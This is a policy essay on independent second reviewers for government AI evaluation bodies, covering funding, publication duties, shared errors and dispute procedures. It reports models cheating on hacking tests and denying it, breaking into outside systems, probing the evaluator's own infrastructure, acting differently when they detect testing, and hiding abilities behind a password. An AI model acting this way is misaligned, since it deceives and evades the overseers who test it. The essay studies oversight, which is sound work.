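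An expiry date has some merit, since it forces Congress to re-examine a young field. But as the date approaches, it could also make the centre more anxious to please whoever controls Congress.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew that amendment and a proposal to lift the limit on technical experts. He conceded that nobody could yet say how much money the centre needs. Transformer traced the lower figure to a House rule that stops new bills from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

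A second reviewer should have its own line in the budget, so that cutting the first body's funding doesn't automatically cut the reviewer's. A government could also borrow NASA's rule on reductions and require someone other than the responsible minister to approve mid-year cuts to either body. A legislature's budget committee could do this, and it would at least know when the minister had asked for a cut.

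### Choosing the parent departments

Evaluators can have trouble criticising an industry that their own department promotes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. When it announced CAISI, it told the centre to test AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A finding that an American model is dangerous could give those governments a good reason to regulate it. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before the Fukushima accident.

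Moving the centre would replace this conflict with others. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has national-security expertise and large computers, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. War has military expertise, but it uses AI itself and had its own dispute with Anthropic. State has more expertise in diplomacy than in software testing.

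The Great American AI Act would have moved the centre out of NIST but kept it in Commerce, and given it the extra job of licensing private auditors. The House bill says only that the Commerce Secretary "may" study a move within the department, and Transformer doesn't expect a move soon. By leaving NIST, the centre could also lose the benefits of being in an agency that has long experience of measurement and is less involved in policy than most of the alternatives.

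In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federally funded research centre sponsored by Commerce. Outside organisations run such centres under long government contracts, so the staff would not be civil servants whom the White House could dismiss directly. Commerce would still control the contract, however, and the proposal's stated purpose is to support the administration's agenda. The laboratory might be a technically strong second reviewer of CAISSI's work, but both would depend on the same department.

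Another bill would make the NSA a stronger second reviewer. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30 if needed. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Because the NSA and CAISSI are in different departments, one cabinet secretary could no longer silence both. A president still could, and the White House was behind the interventions of 2026.

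A reviewer outside the federal government would avoid that problem but might not get access to the models. In November New York launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million partnership. The president doesn't appoint its staff or set its budget. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. In NASA's terms, it has strong managerial and financial independence from Washington but weak technical independence.

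For the United States, the best second reviewer might therefore be a small office under Congress, with a legal right of access to CAISI's raw records and to the models. The office would answer to Congress, and the Congressional Budget Office's record suggests that it would sometimes favour its members' views, but the president could not order it to stop publishing. In Britain, a simpler option is for the proposed regulator to answer to a different minister from AISI and have its own duty to report to Parliament.

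### A duty to publish

When an evaluator can choose whether to publish, outsiders can't tell whether its silence about a new model means it found no danger, found one and didn't disclose it, or never ran a test. The House bill would not fix this. The yearly report under the bill would cover the centre's budget, goals, staffing gaps, foreign competition and emerging capabilities, but it would not have to list the models tested or the results. The Commerce Secretary would submit the report, so Congress would not hear from the director independently.

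*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI companies' decisions about their models. The public would get a summary of each decision, and a supervisor would see the full record. Anyone who withheld part of the summary would have to say why and for how long. The existence of every record would be public, even when its contents were secret.

The same rule would suit evaluation bodies. For example, each body could be required to publish a summary of a few pages within a month of a model's release. The summary would state which version the body tested, the kinds of danger it looked for, its conclusion and its main doubts. A classified annex would hold the test questions, the working attacks and anything learned from intelligence sources. The other reviewer and a legislative committee with security clearance would both receive the annex, so that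 someone outside the minister's control could check whether the summary was fair.

Some delays would be reasonable, for instance while a developer fixes a weakness that attackers could use. The body could announce at once that it was withholding a finding, then publish it when the repair was ready or a fixed period ran out. A minister could ask for a longer delay, but the request would go into the record that the committee sees. Under such a rule, the White House would have had to change the law or openly break it to stop the American centre's reports in June.

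Each body would also need the right to publish without the other's approval. A joint statement is easier for ministers to use, but if both must agree to the text, either can remove a warning from it.

The duty could backfire where testing is voluntary, because a developer that fears a bad report can refuse the test. Developers might also prefer the less thorough of the two bodies. A legal power to demand access would solve this, and the House of Commons committee wants one for Britain. Until a government has that power, its evaluators could publish a list of the major models they have not tested and name the developers that refused.

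## Giving each reviewer its own evidence and measuring shared errors

Even a well-protected reviewer can't reach its own conclusion without enough evidence. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would do the same thing again in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

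### What a second reviewer needs

| The reviewer needs | Without it, the reviewer can't conclude |
|---|---|
| The same version of the model | That the first body was wrong, since the two may have tested different models |
| Enough time and computing power | That the model is unable to do something |
| Raw transcripts of the first body's runs | That the model's successes in those runs came from skill |
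| The first body's protocol | Why two results differ, or which planned tests the first body left out |
| Security clearance, where tests are classified | That the official threshold is sensible, or that officials applied it correctly |

A model's name doesn't identify its version, so two reviewers who had each tested a different version of Claude Mythos Preview would have seemed to disagree about Cooling Tower. Developers may also keep changing a model while outsiders test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that replication requires stable access, meaning the developer keeps the tested version available after a newer one replaces it.

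In 2024 AISI also asked developers to let it fine-tune the model (train it further). *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless they received a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often brought the hidden ability back. A reviewer who could only send prompts, and didn't know the password, would probably have reported that the models were weak.

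Outside testers often have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and that several groups often share one connection with a usage cap. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. At that rate, a reviewer who could run only one copy at a time would need about three weeks for twelve attempts.

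McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team led by AISI staff, measured how much elicitation changes a score in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. But larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on a set of programming tasks and on a set of medical questions.

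These averages are rough because the gains varied widely between models and the study used only 12 mathematics problems. Still, two competent reviewers could get quite different scores just because one had more money. The problem seems to be growing, since newer models make better use of large budgets. On AISI's set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

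A second reviewer with a small budget can therefore confirm a danger more easily than rule one out. Measurements of how safely a model behaves may depend less on the set-up. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Gringras's study of six frontier models (sample size 62,808), in which the software around a model had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

Small rules in a protocol can matter as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by about 9 points, but by about 25 points if the software also reported whether each answer was right. A reviewer who didn't know which rule the first body had used could not explain such a gap. AISI said in 2024 that, before it receives a model, it approves its methods and a draft report showing the kinds of claims it expects to make. A second reviewer with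 those documents could also spot a planned test missing from the final report.

Transcripts often reveal cheating that scores don't. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI had five models each make 475 attempts at hacking exercises. Claude Mythos Preview broke the rules least often, in 7.8% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1%. Some models looked for answers online, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. Reviewers still need to read the transcripts, because when asked, the models called their own conduct wrong less than half the time (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). AISI relies on human readers and an automated monitor, which may have missed some cases. A second reviewer could run a different monitor over the same transcripts without needing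 the model.

Classified tests need a reviewer with clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the American arrangement because the NSA Director both sets the standard for cyber abilities and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But the NSA is also part of the Pentagon, so the centres would have technical independence without much managerial or financial independence.

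### When to withhold the first verdict

The second reviewer should normally sign and date its own verdict before it sees the first body's scores or conclusions. Otherwise its verdict may shift towards them, as the outside forecasts studied by Merola and Pérez seem to have shifted towards governments' optimistic figures.

How much to withhold depends on the second reviewer's task. If it is running its own tests, it should also plan them before reading the first body's protocol, because it might otherwise copy a time limit without noticing that it is too short. Once its plan is settled, it can read the protocol and add anything it forgot. A reviewer rechecking existing work needs the protocol and transcripts from the start, so only the scores and conclusions can stay hidden. The transcripts will reveal some results, such as whether an agent took over a network, but the reviewer can still judge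 independently what those results mean.

Safety warnings are an exception to keeping each reviewer's evidence separate. During AISI's study, a faulty exercise had no solution, and one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A body that sees something like this should tell the other reviewer before that reviewer starts testing the same model. It should also share a finding immediately if the other reviewer's job is to reproduce it.

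The secrecy also needs an end date, or a slow second reviewer could delay a public warning. If the first body has to publish before the second has finished, the second report should say so, and readers should give less weight to any agreement between the two reports.

### Where shared errors come from

Evaluators save a lot of work by sharing software. AISI gives away Inspect, the program it uses to run tests, and released more of its evaluation software in June 2026. But a fault in shared software or a shared benchmark can mislead everyone who uses it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined a benchmark whose automatic grader gave the same score, 0.987, to a correct set of records and to an invented one. An empty data file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648. Reviewers who all relied on this grader could have agreed with each other and still been wrong.

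*What Lies Beyond Perception* cites research by Goel and colleagues showing that AI graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Two reviewers who use the same grader may therefore overrate the same model. Sharing training data can also lead reviewers to make the same errors. Goyal and colleagues built lie detectors for four language models and tested them on pairs of one lie and one honest answer. The detectors with the most data and access picked out the lie about 99% of the time when it was a type they had been trained on, but only 67% of the time when it was a new type. Guessing would get 50%. Two reviewers who trained detectors on the same collection of lies would probably miss many of the same new ones.

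Shared test environments carry the same risk. If an institute had borrowed Zero Energy, for example, the models it tested would have had the same head start that the configuration mistake gave OpenAI's models. Reviewers can share basic software, but each should build its own version of the few tests that could decide a release and grade them separately. They should also test their graders with deliberately wrong answers, which takes little effort and would have exposed the faulty grader.

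Developers are another source of shared error because they brief every reviewer. In 2024, AISI asked developers for advice on elicitation and for their internal results, which it uses to calibrate its own. Both help a reviewer notice when its tests are too weak. But if a developer's own tests were also too weak, two reviewers might each find matching results reassuring and stop looking. Some developers share even less. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A reviewer can't check such an assurance without seeing the results. A government could have one of its two reviewers finish a first round of tests before hearing from the developer, then ask for full internal reports instead of summaries.

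Evaluation bodies also recruit from the same few companies. People who learned to test models at one laboratory may make the same assumptions about which dangers are realistic or how much elicitation is enough. It isn't clear how much this matters. A rule against hiring from developers would exclude many people who know how to do the work, so it would be better for each reviewer to disclose its team's recent employers and include some people who have never worked for a developer.

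The hardest shared error to remove may come from the models themselves. A model that suspects it is being tested may change its behaviour, and two reviewers using similar tests would both record the changed behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider problem, in which several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

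A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always look safer. In November two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar moments in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

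The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered a lot. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. In the latter case, they may have treated the warning as a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

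OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. Two reviewers with similar tests could therefore be right about which of two models is safer, but wrong about how often either one misbehaves. Comparing test results with real use would help, but developers hold most of the records of real use. A second reviewer can at least build its test environment separately, so that the two environments don't share the same signs of being a test. The reviewer will have to keep rebuilding its environment, since newer models are better at spotting artificial details.

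### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When two reviewers agree, they may both be right or share an error. Two measurements can help tell these cases apart, although neither is precise. The numbers below are invented.

*Capture-recapture* is a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in the next catch are marked. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 weaknesses in a model's safeguards and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12, so it seems to find about half of all weaknesses. Its 10 should then be about half of the total, which gives an estimate of 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together the reviewers found 16 different weaknesses (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain unfound.

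Shared errors make this estimate too low. Suppose the model also has 10 weaknesses that neither reviewer could find because both used the same software. The reviewers would report the same numbers and still estimate that 4 weaknesses remained, when the true figure was 14. The estimate is also too low if some weaknesses are easy for everyone to find, because these increase the overlap. It is too high if the reviewers divided the work between them, because they would find few of the same weaknesses even if together they had found nearly all the weaknesses in the model.

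Chance also affects the estimate. If there really were 20 weaknesses and the searches were unrelated, an overlap of 5 or 7 would be more likely than an overlap of exactly 6. An overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 24, and 7 would give about 17. A minister should therefore treat the estimate as a rough minimum, useful mainly for deciding whether to keep looking. The method also requires reviewers to search before they see each other's lists, which is another reason to withhold the first verdict.

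The other measurement uses *planted cases*, like the hidden skill tests that Kalkar and colleagues suggested for private auditors. Goyal and colleagues mention one such exercise, in which researchers looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not.

A reviewer that catches all 30 planted cases could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. With a true miss rate of 9.5%, it would have a 5% chance of catching all 30 (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 9.5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 cases without a miss.

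Giving both reviewers the same planted cases also measures their shared errors, which determine how much protection a second reviewer adds. Suppose each misses 6 of the 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, they would both miss about 1.2 cases on average (30 × 0.2 × 0.2). If half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, as in the earlier example, the average rises to about 3.3. Thirty cases are barely enough to distinguish these two situations, since reviewers with unrelated mistakes would still share three or more misses about one time in 13. Governments could pool results from several years, though the reviewers and the models would change in the meantime.

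Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can specify how a nuclear plant might fail, but frontier AI systems are too general for this, so planted cases are bound to leave out some dangers.

### Making the evidence checkable at a reasonable cost

Outsiders could check evaluations more easily if reviewers reported them in a standard form. Goyal and colleagues describe a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", which would state, among other things, what access the evaluator had. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report how scores change with the computing budget instead of giving a single figure. A government could combine these ideas by requiring both reviewers to list the model version, software, graders, budget and developer briefings they used. Anyone could then compare the lists to see which errors the reviewers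 might share.

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure. A public summary with a classified annex is one form of this. Charnock and colleagues discuss secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where reviewers can test a model without being able to copy it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the data behind it. They think these tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them widely. Until then, reviewers can use guarded reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file.

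Developers have reasonable objections to a second reviewer. They have to assign staff to supervise it, and longer testing may delay a release. More people also learn how to defeat the model's safeguards, and one of them could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as appointing one person to coordinate all outside testing. They also suggest matching access to the stakes. For a minor update, reviewers might only need to send queries, while a dramatic jump in ability might justify letting them examine the model's internal workings.

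The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and reviewers can sometimes bargain over access. On average, lie detectors with 3,000 transcripts but no view of a model's internals picked out the lie 90% of the time. With only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, the figure was 92%, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 98%. So a developer that won't reveal a model's internals could make up much of the difference by offering more transcripts, at least for familiar types of lie. But when the researchers simulated a developer that secretly substituted a model's answer to a different question, detectors that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, however much data they had.

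Reviewers' own costs may be a tighter limit. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that building one harder hacking test responsibly would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws. These can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid for them too. Few governments could afford to duplicate every test at those prices, so the second reviewer may be limited to checking transcripts for all but the most important dangers.

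Both reviewers could also work during the same weeks, so that the developer prepares the model and its security arrangements only once. Each would still need its own connection to the model, because if they shared a usage cap, every run by one reviewer would leave less time for the other.

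## Handling disagreements and appeals

Two reviewers who keep their evidence separate will sometimes reach opposite verdicts. Someone then has to quickly find out why, because the developer is waiting and the model may be dangerous. A government should write the procedure for resolving disputes before the first one arises, because once officials know which verdict a rule would favour, they will argue about the rule as well as the verdict.

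### A two-week procedure

This timetable fits the two-week hold suggested earlier, in which either reviewer can stop a release while a third tests the model.

| Day | Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Each body writes its claim in one sentence, naming the model version, the harm and the threshold | The two lead evaluators |
| 3–4 | They exchange transcripts, methods and whatever the developer told them | Both bodies |
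| 5 | They choose a test whose result they predict differently | Both bodies; the third reviewer chooses if they can't agree |
| 6–11 | The test runs | The third reviewer, with both bodies watching |
| 12 | Each body publishes its view, with a joint list of what they still dispute | Each body controls its own text |
| 14 | Decision on the model, with reasons | The minister, or a regulator if there is one |

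The reviewers decide what the evidence shows, and the minister decides how much risk to accept. Until there is a decision, the developer cannot release a new model. A model that the public already uses stays online, but the developer restricts the disputed ability, unless both reviewers want the whole model withdrawn. If there is no decision by the end of day 14, the hold expires unless the developer plans to publish the weights.

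Neither British nor American evaluators can force a developer to wait, so they would need the developer to agree before testing starts. The American order also limits early access to 30 days, so both bodies would have to finish their own tests by day 16.

### Glyphosate and the question each body asked

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews pesticides for the European Union, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

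The two bodies had partly answered different questions. EFSA assessed only glyphosate, while IARC also looked at products containing it, whose other ingredients might themselves be harmful. Specialists quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought both bodies were probably right in their own contexts. They also distinguished a hazard, which can cause cancer at some dose, from a risk, which depends on people's actual exposure.

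That explanation was incomplete. EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard, and IARC had also assessed glyphosate by itself, so some of the disagreement was real. EFSA had studies that IARC did not. But in a January 2016 reply to Christopher Portier, a scientist who had contributed to IARC's report, EFSA said that both bodies had used the same evidence on people. EFSA found it less credible that glyphosate had caused the cancers in those studies, partly because it had already reached different conclusions about tumours in animals and damage to genes. The reviewers would therefore have done best to start with the animal and genetic evidence, since their disagreement there affected how they read everything else.

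Both sides also needed more data, which later narrowed the dispute but did not end it. Portier (2016) noted that the only study to follow a large group of pesticide users over time had found a relative risk of 1.1 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, where 1 means no effect. With just 92 cases, the range of uncertainty ran from 0.7 to 1.9, so the risk could have been lower than normal or nearly double. A larger follow-up of the same group, published in 2018, again found no link, but a 2019 analysis that combined it with other studies still reported a 41% higher risk among the most exposed people.

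The exchange of data went badly. Members of the European Parliament asked EFSA in 2016 for details of unpublished industry studies. EFSA refused part of the request, and an EU court overturned the refusal only in March 2019, after the EU had renewed glyphosate's licence. When EFSA reviewed a reanalysis of the animal studies by Portier, one of its critics, it had to make assumptions to interpret the findings. Two AI evaluators who disagree should therefore give each other their analysis code along with their results.

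IARC and EFSA at least argued in public. In *Letter from Dr Wild to Bernhard Url*, Wild objected on IARC's behalf to EFSA's statement that IARC had grouped all glyphosate products together, and asked EFSA to post his objections beside its own letters. EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2016) makes the exchange available to readers.

EU food law contains much of the procedure that AI evaluators need. EFSA must watch for early signs that its scientific opinions conflict with another body's, and share information with that body. If the other body is also part of the EU, the two must either resolve the conflict or publish a joint document explaining the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. This last duty did not apply to EFSA's disagreement with IARC, which is not an EU body.

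### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for artillery rockets. Iraq already made a rocket from tubes of the same alloy and diameter.

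The CIA and the Energy Department were both asking what Iraq's tubes were for, but they had not agreed on a test that could settle it. The CIA had contractors spin sample tubes at high speed. A tube that survives spinning may still be meant for a rocket, so passing this test could not have shown that the CIA was right. Visiting Iraq's rocket factories was a better test, because the two theories led to different predictions about what was there. If the Energy Department was right, inspectors should find rockets, drawings and orders that matched the tubes.

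United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for anything except rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

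The correct view had been on paper for months. The secret National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which set out the agencies' joint judgement, included objections to the centrifuge theory from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau. In the public version, the government wrote only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not know that these included the centrifuge experts. The Energy Department had also weakened its own position by agreeing, on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, which meant it could be counted on the CIA's side of that larger question.

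AI reviewers can avoid both problems by naming who holds each view and giving a separate verdict on each claim. For example, they would judge whether a model can break into a particular network separately from whether the model is too dangerous to release.

Officials had a good way to settle the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. They could have tried Amazon's technique on Fable and on rival public models, then asked graders who didn't know which model wrote each answer whether Fable gave an attacker anything extra. If it didn't, the warning would have been a poor reason to ban Fable alone. This might have taken a few days, but officials issued their order after about a day.

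### What outsiders could check about DeepSeek

CAISI has already had a long public argument about its methods, over its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow planted instructions meant to hijack them. In the same announcement, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates".

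In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored open models and so has a stake in the argument, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. He complained, fairly, that nobody could reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. He also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the four American models in the evaluation was gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. His third complaint was that CAISI had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and its weights, which people can run on their own computers.

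Outsiders could check the jailbreaking result fairly easily, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* cites other researchers who also found the company's safeguards easy to bypass. But it applies CAISI's 12-times figure to jailbreaking, when CAISI had measured it for hijacking, a mistake even a careful reader can make when a government announces several findings at once.

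The argument resumed in May 2026 over a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. It had also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, replied that three of the nine benchmarks explained the large gap. CAISI's own scores support this, since V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and by no more than 7 on the other six. One of the three, PortBench, is a private test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. Another is a set of hacking exercises. CAISI ran only some of them on V4 and estimated its results on the rest statistically.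 The third is ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning test for which CAISI calculated scores differently from the test's owners.

The scoring method probably matters least. A reader's comment on *how far behind are open models* gives GPT-5.5's official score as 85%, compared with 79% from CAISI, and an Anthropic model's official score is higher than CAISI's by about the same amount. If V4's score rose by as much, the gap would hardly change.

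Brand and Lambert's other objection was to how CAISI elicited the models' abilities. CAISI ran coding tasks with simple software and a fixed budget, although developers train models to work with more elaborate tools. They pointed to Bun, a real programming tool that had moved to a new language in a million-line change, a kind of job that is beyond current models, judging by such benchmarks. CAISI partly accepts the objection, saying that its scores on one public coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and budget.

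Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, which has public data and code, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore within the range for private tests, and the disagreement may come from the kind of test used. It is still unclear why the two kinds of test give different results.

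Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or very similar ones, in which case the private tests are the better guide. Or evaluators who want to keep their questions secret may use outside hosting companies that run open models badly. The second explanation seems less likely for CAISI, which ran V4 on rented servers under its own control and matched the developer's score.

A deciding test would run each model on new tasks that neither developer had seen, both in CAISI's simple software and in the tools that suit that model best. If V4 did much worse on new tasks than on old public ones of equal difficulty, while GPT-5.5 did not, that would support CAISI's approach. If better tools closed most of the gap, Brand and Lambert would have the better case. Brand and Lambert say in their article that they don't fully agree with each other, since Brand thinks open models are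 closer to the leaders than Lambert does. Two official reviewers should report their differences in roughly the same way on day 12.

CAISI's later reports don't mention its critics, but they do meet some of the complaints. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese model, the evaluators labelled their benchmarks as public or private and set the developer's claims beside their own results. Where Z.ai compared its model's coding with that of recent Anthropic models, they added a comment explaining why they disagreed. They also disclosed that mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without Z.ai's recommended instructions. ARC-AGI-2 was no longer on their list. (The report is from July 2026, so the June halt on publishing evidently had exceptions.)

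PortBench remained private, though, and V4's hacking score was still an estimate. Outsiders also cannot verify that CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance. CAISI could fix this by giving the list to another agency before testing begins. It could also let a critic who signs a confidentiality agreement rerun PortBench, and answer technical objections in writing within a month.

### Appeals by developers

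A developer that appeals wants a particular answer, so its appeal needs different rules from a dispute between reviewers. European drug law offers a good model. A company that receives a negative opinion from the European Medicines Agency's committee has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from receiving the opinion to submit detailed reasons. The committee then has 60 days to reconsider. It must appoint a new rapporteur and, where necessary, a new co-rapporteur, so that the people who led the first assessment don't judge the objections to it. The whole committee still gives the final opinion, so many of the same members vote twice.

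The company can contest only the points it raised at the start, using only data that existed at the time of the first opinion. These limits prevent an appeal from becoming a new application. An AI evaluator could allow new tests, which are much quicker than drug trials, but only on the same version of the model. A repaired model should count as a new submission.

The committee sometimes changes its mind. In July 2024 it rejected lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, because of the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after a re-examination, it recommended the drug for a narrower group that excluded patients with two copies of a gene that raises the risk. About 9% of patients in this group had swelling, compared with about 13% in the wider group. The company succeeded partly by seeking approval for fewer patients. An AI developer might similarly accept a release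 limited to vetted customers.

Other appeals fail. In October 2023 the committee confirmed its rejection of Albrioza, a drug for motor neurone disease that American regulators had approved. The following year a larger trial found no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug from sale.

A few cases aren't enough to estimate how often re-examination improves a decision, and a success rate would be hard to interpret anyway because companies choose which opinions to contest. But developers appeal only when an evaluator holds a model back, so appeals can correct a mistaken finding that a model is unsafe, but not a mistaken finding that it is safe.

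In the earlier example, one reviewer holds back 17 models, of which 8 are dangerous and 9 acceptable. Suppose every developer appeals to a new reviewer who has the same error rates and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. The new reviewer releases about 8 of the acceptable models, but also 1.6 of the dangerous ones. False alarms fall from 9 to 0.9, and misses rise from 2 to 3.6. This kind of appeal has the same effect as requiring two reviewers to agree before holding a model.

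The EU's AI Act gives developers several rights, but no right to a second technical assessment. Starting six months after the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reassess the designation, but must give new and detailed reasons. Before restricting a model, the Commission must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond, although it can act first in an emergency.

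The developer can also sue within two months. The decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, so a restricted model would usually stay restricted. Judges have full power to change a fine, but they defer more to the Commission on complex technical judgements. A developer might also win only after newer models had replaced the disputed one. The Commission could help developers more by having evaluators who had not worked on the first assessment repeat the disputed tests within the 10 working days.

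### Challenging a verdict that a model is safe

When an evaluator clears a model, nobody with money at stake has a reason to appeal. The people a mistake would harm may not know the model was tested. They would also struggle in court, because anyone asking EU judges to annul a decision addressed to someone else generally has to show that it affects them directly and individually.

Other regulators have simpler procedures for raising concerns. Anyone can petition the US Food and Drug Administration to change a decision, and the agency must respond within 180 days, though an interim reply is enough. In Britain, approved consumer groups such as Which? can make a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to be harming consumers, and the competition regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days.

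An AI evaluation body could accept challenges from approved universities, security researchers and consumer groups, and answer them publicly within 30 days. A challenger would need to either supply a reproducible transcript or identify a specific flaw in the published method. The second reviewer should handle the challenge so that the body that cleared the model doesn't judge its own work.

The benefit of a challenge depends on how well outsiders choose which models to challenge. In the example, one reviewer clears 83 models, including 2 dangerous ones. If outsiders challenge 10 of these, including both dangerous ones, a fresh review catches 1.6 dangerous models on average and adds 0.8 false alarms. Ten models picked at random would include a dangerous one only about a quarter of the time, so a fresh review would catch about 0.2 dangerous models on average and add about one false alarm. The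 requirement for specific evidence is therefore worth keeping, even though it will exclude some people with justified worries.

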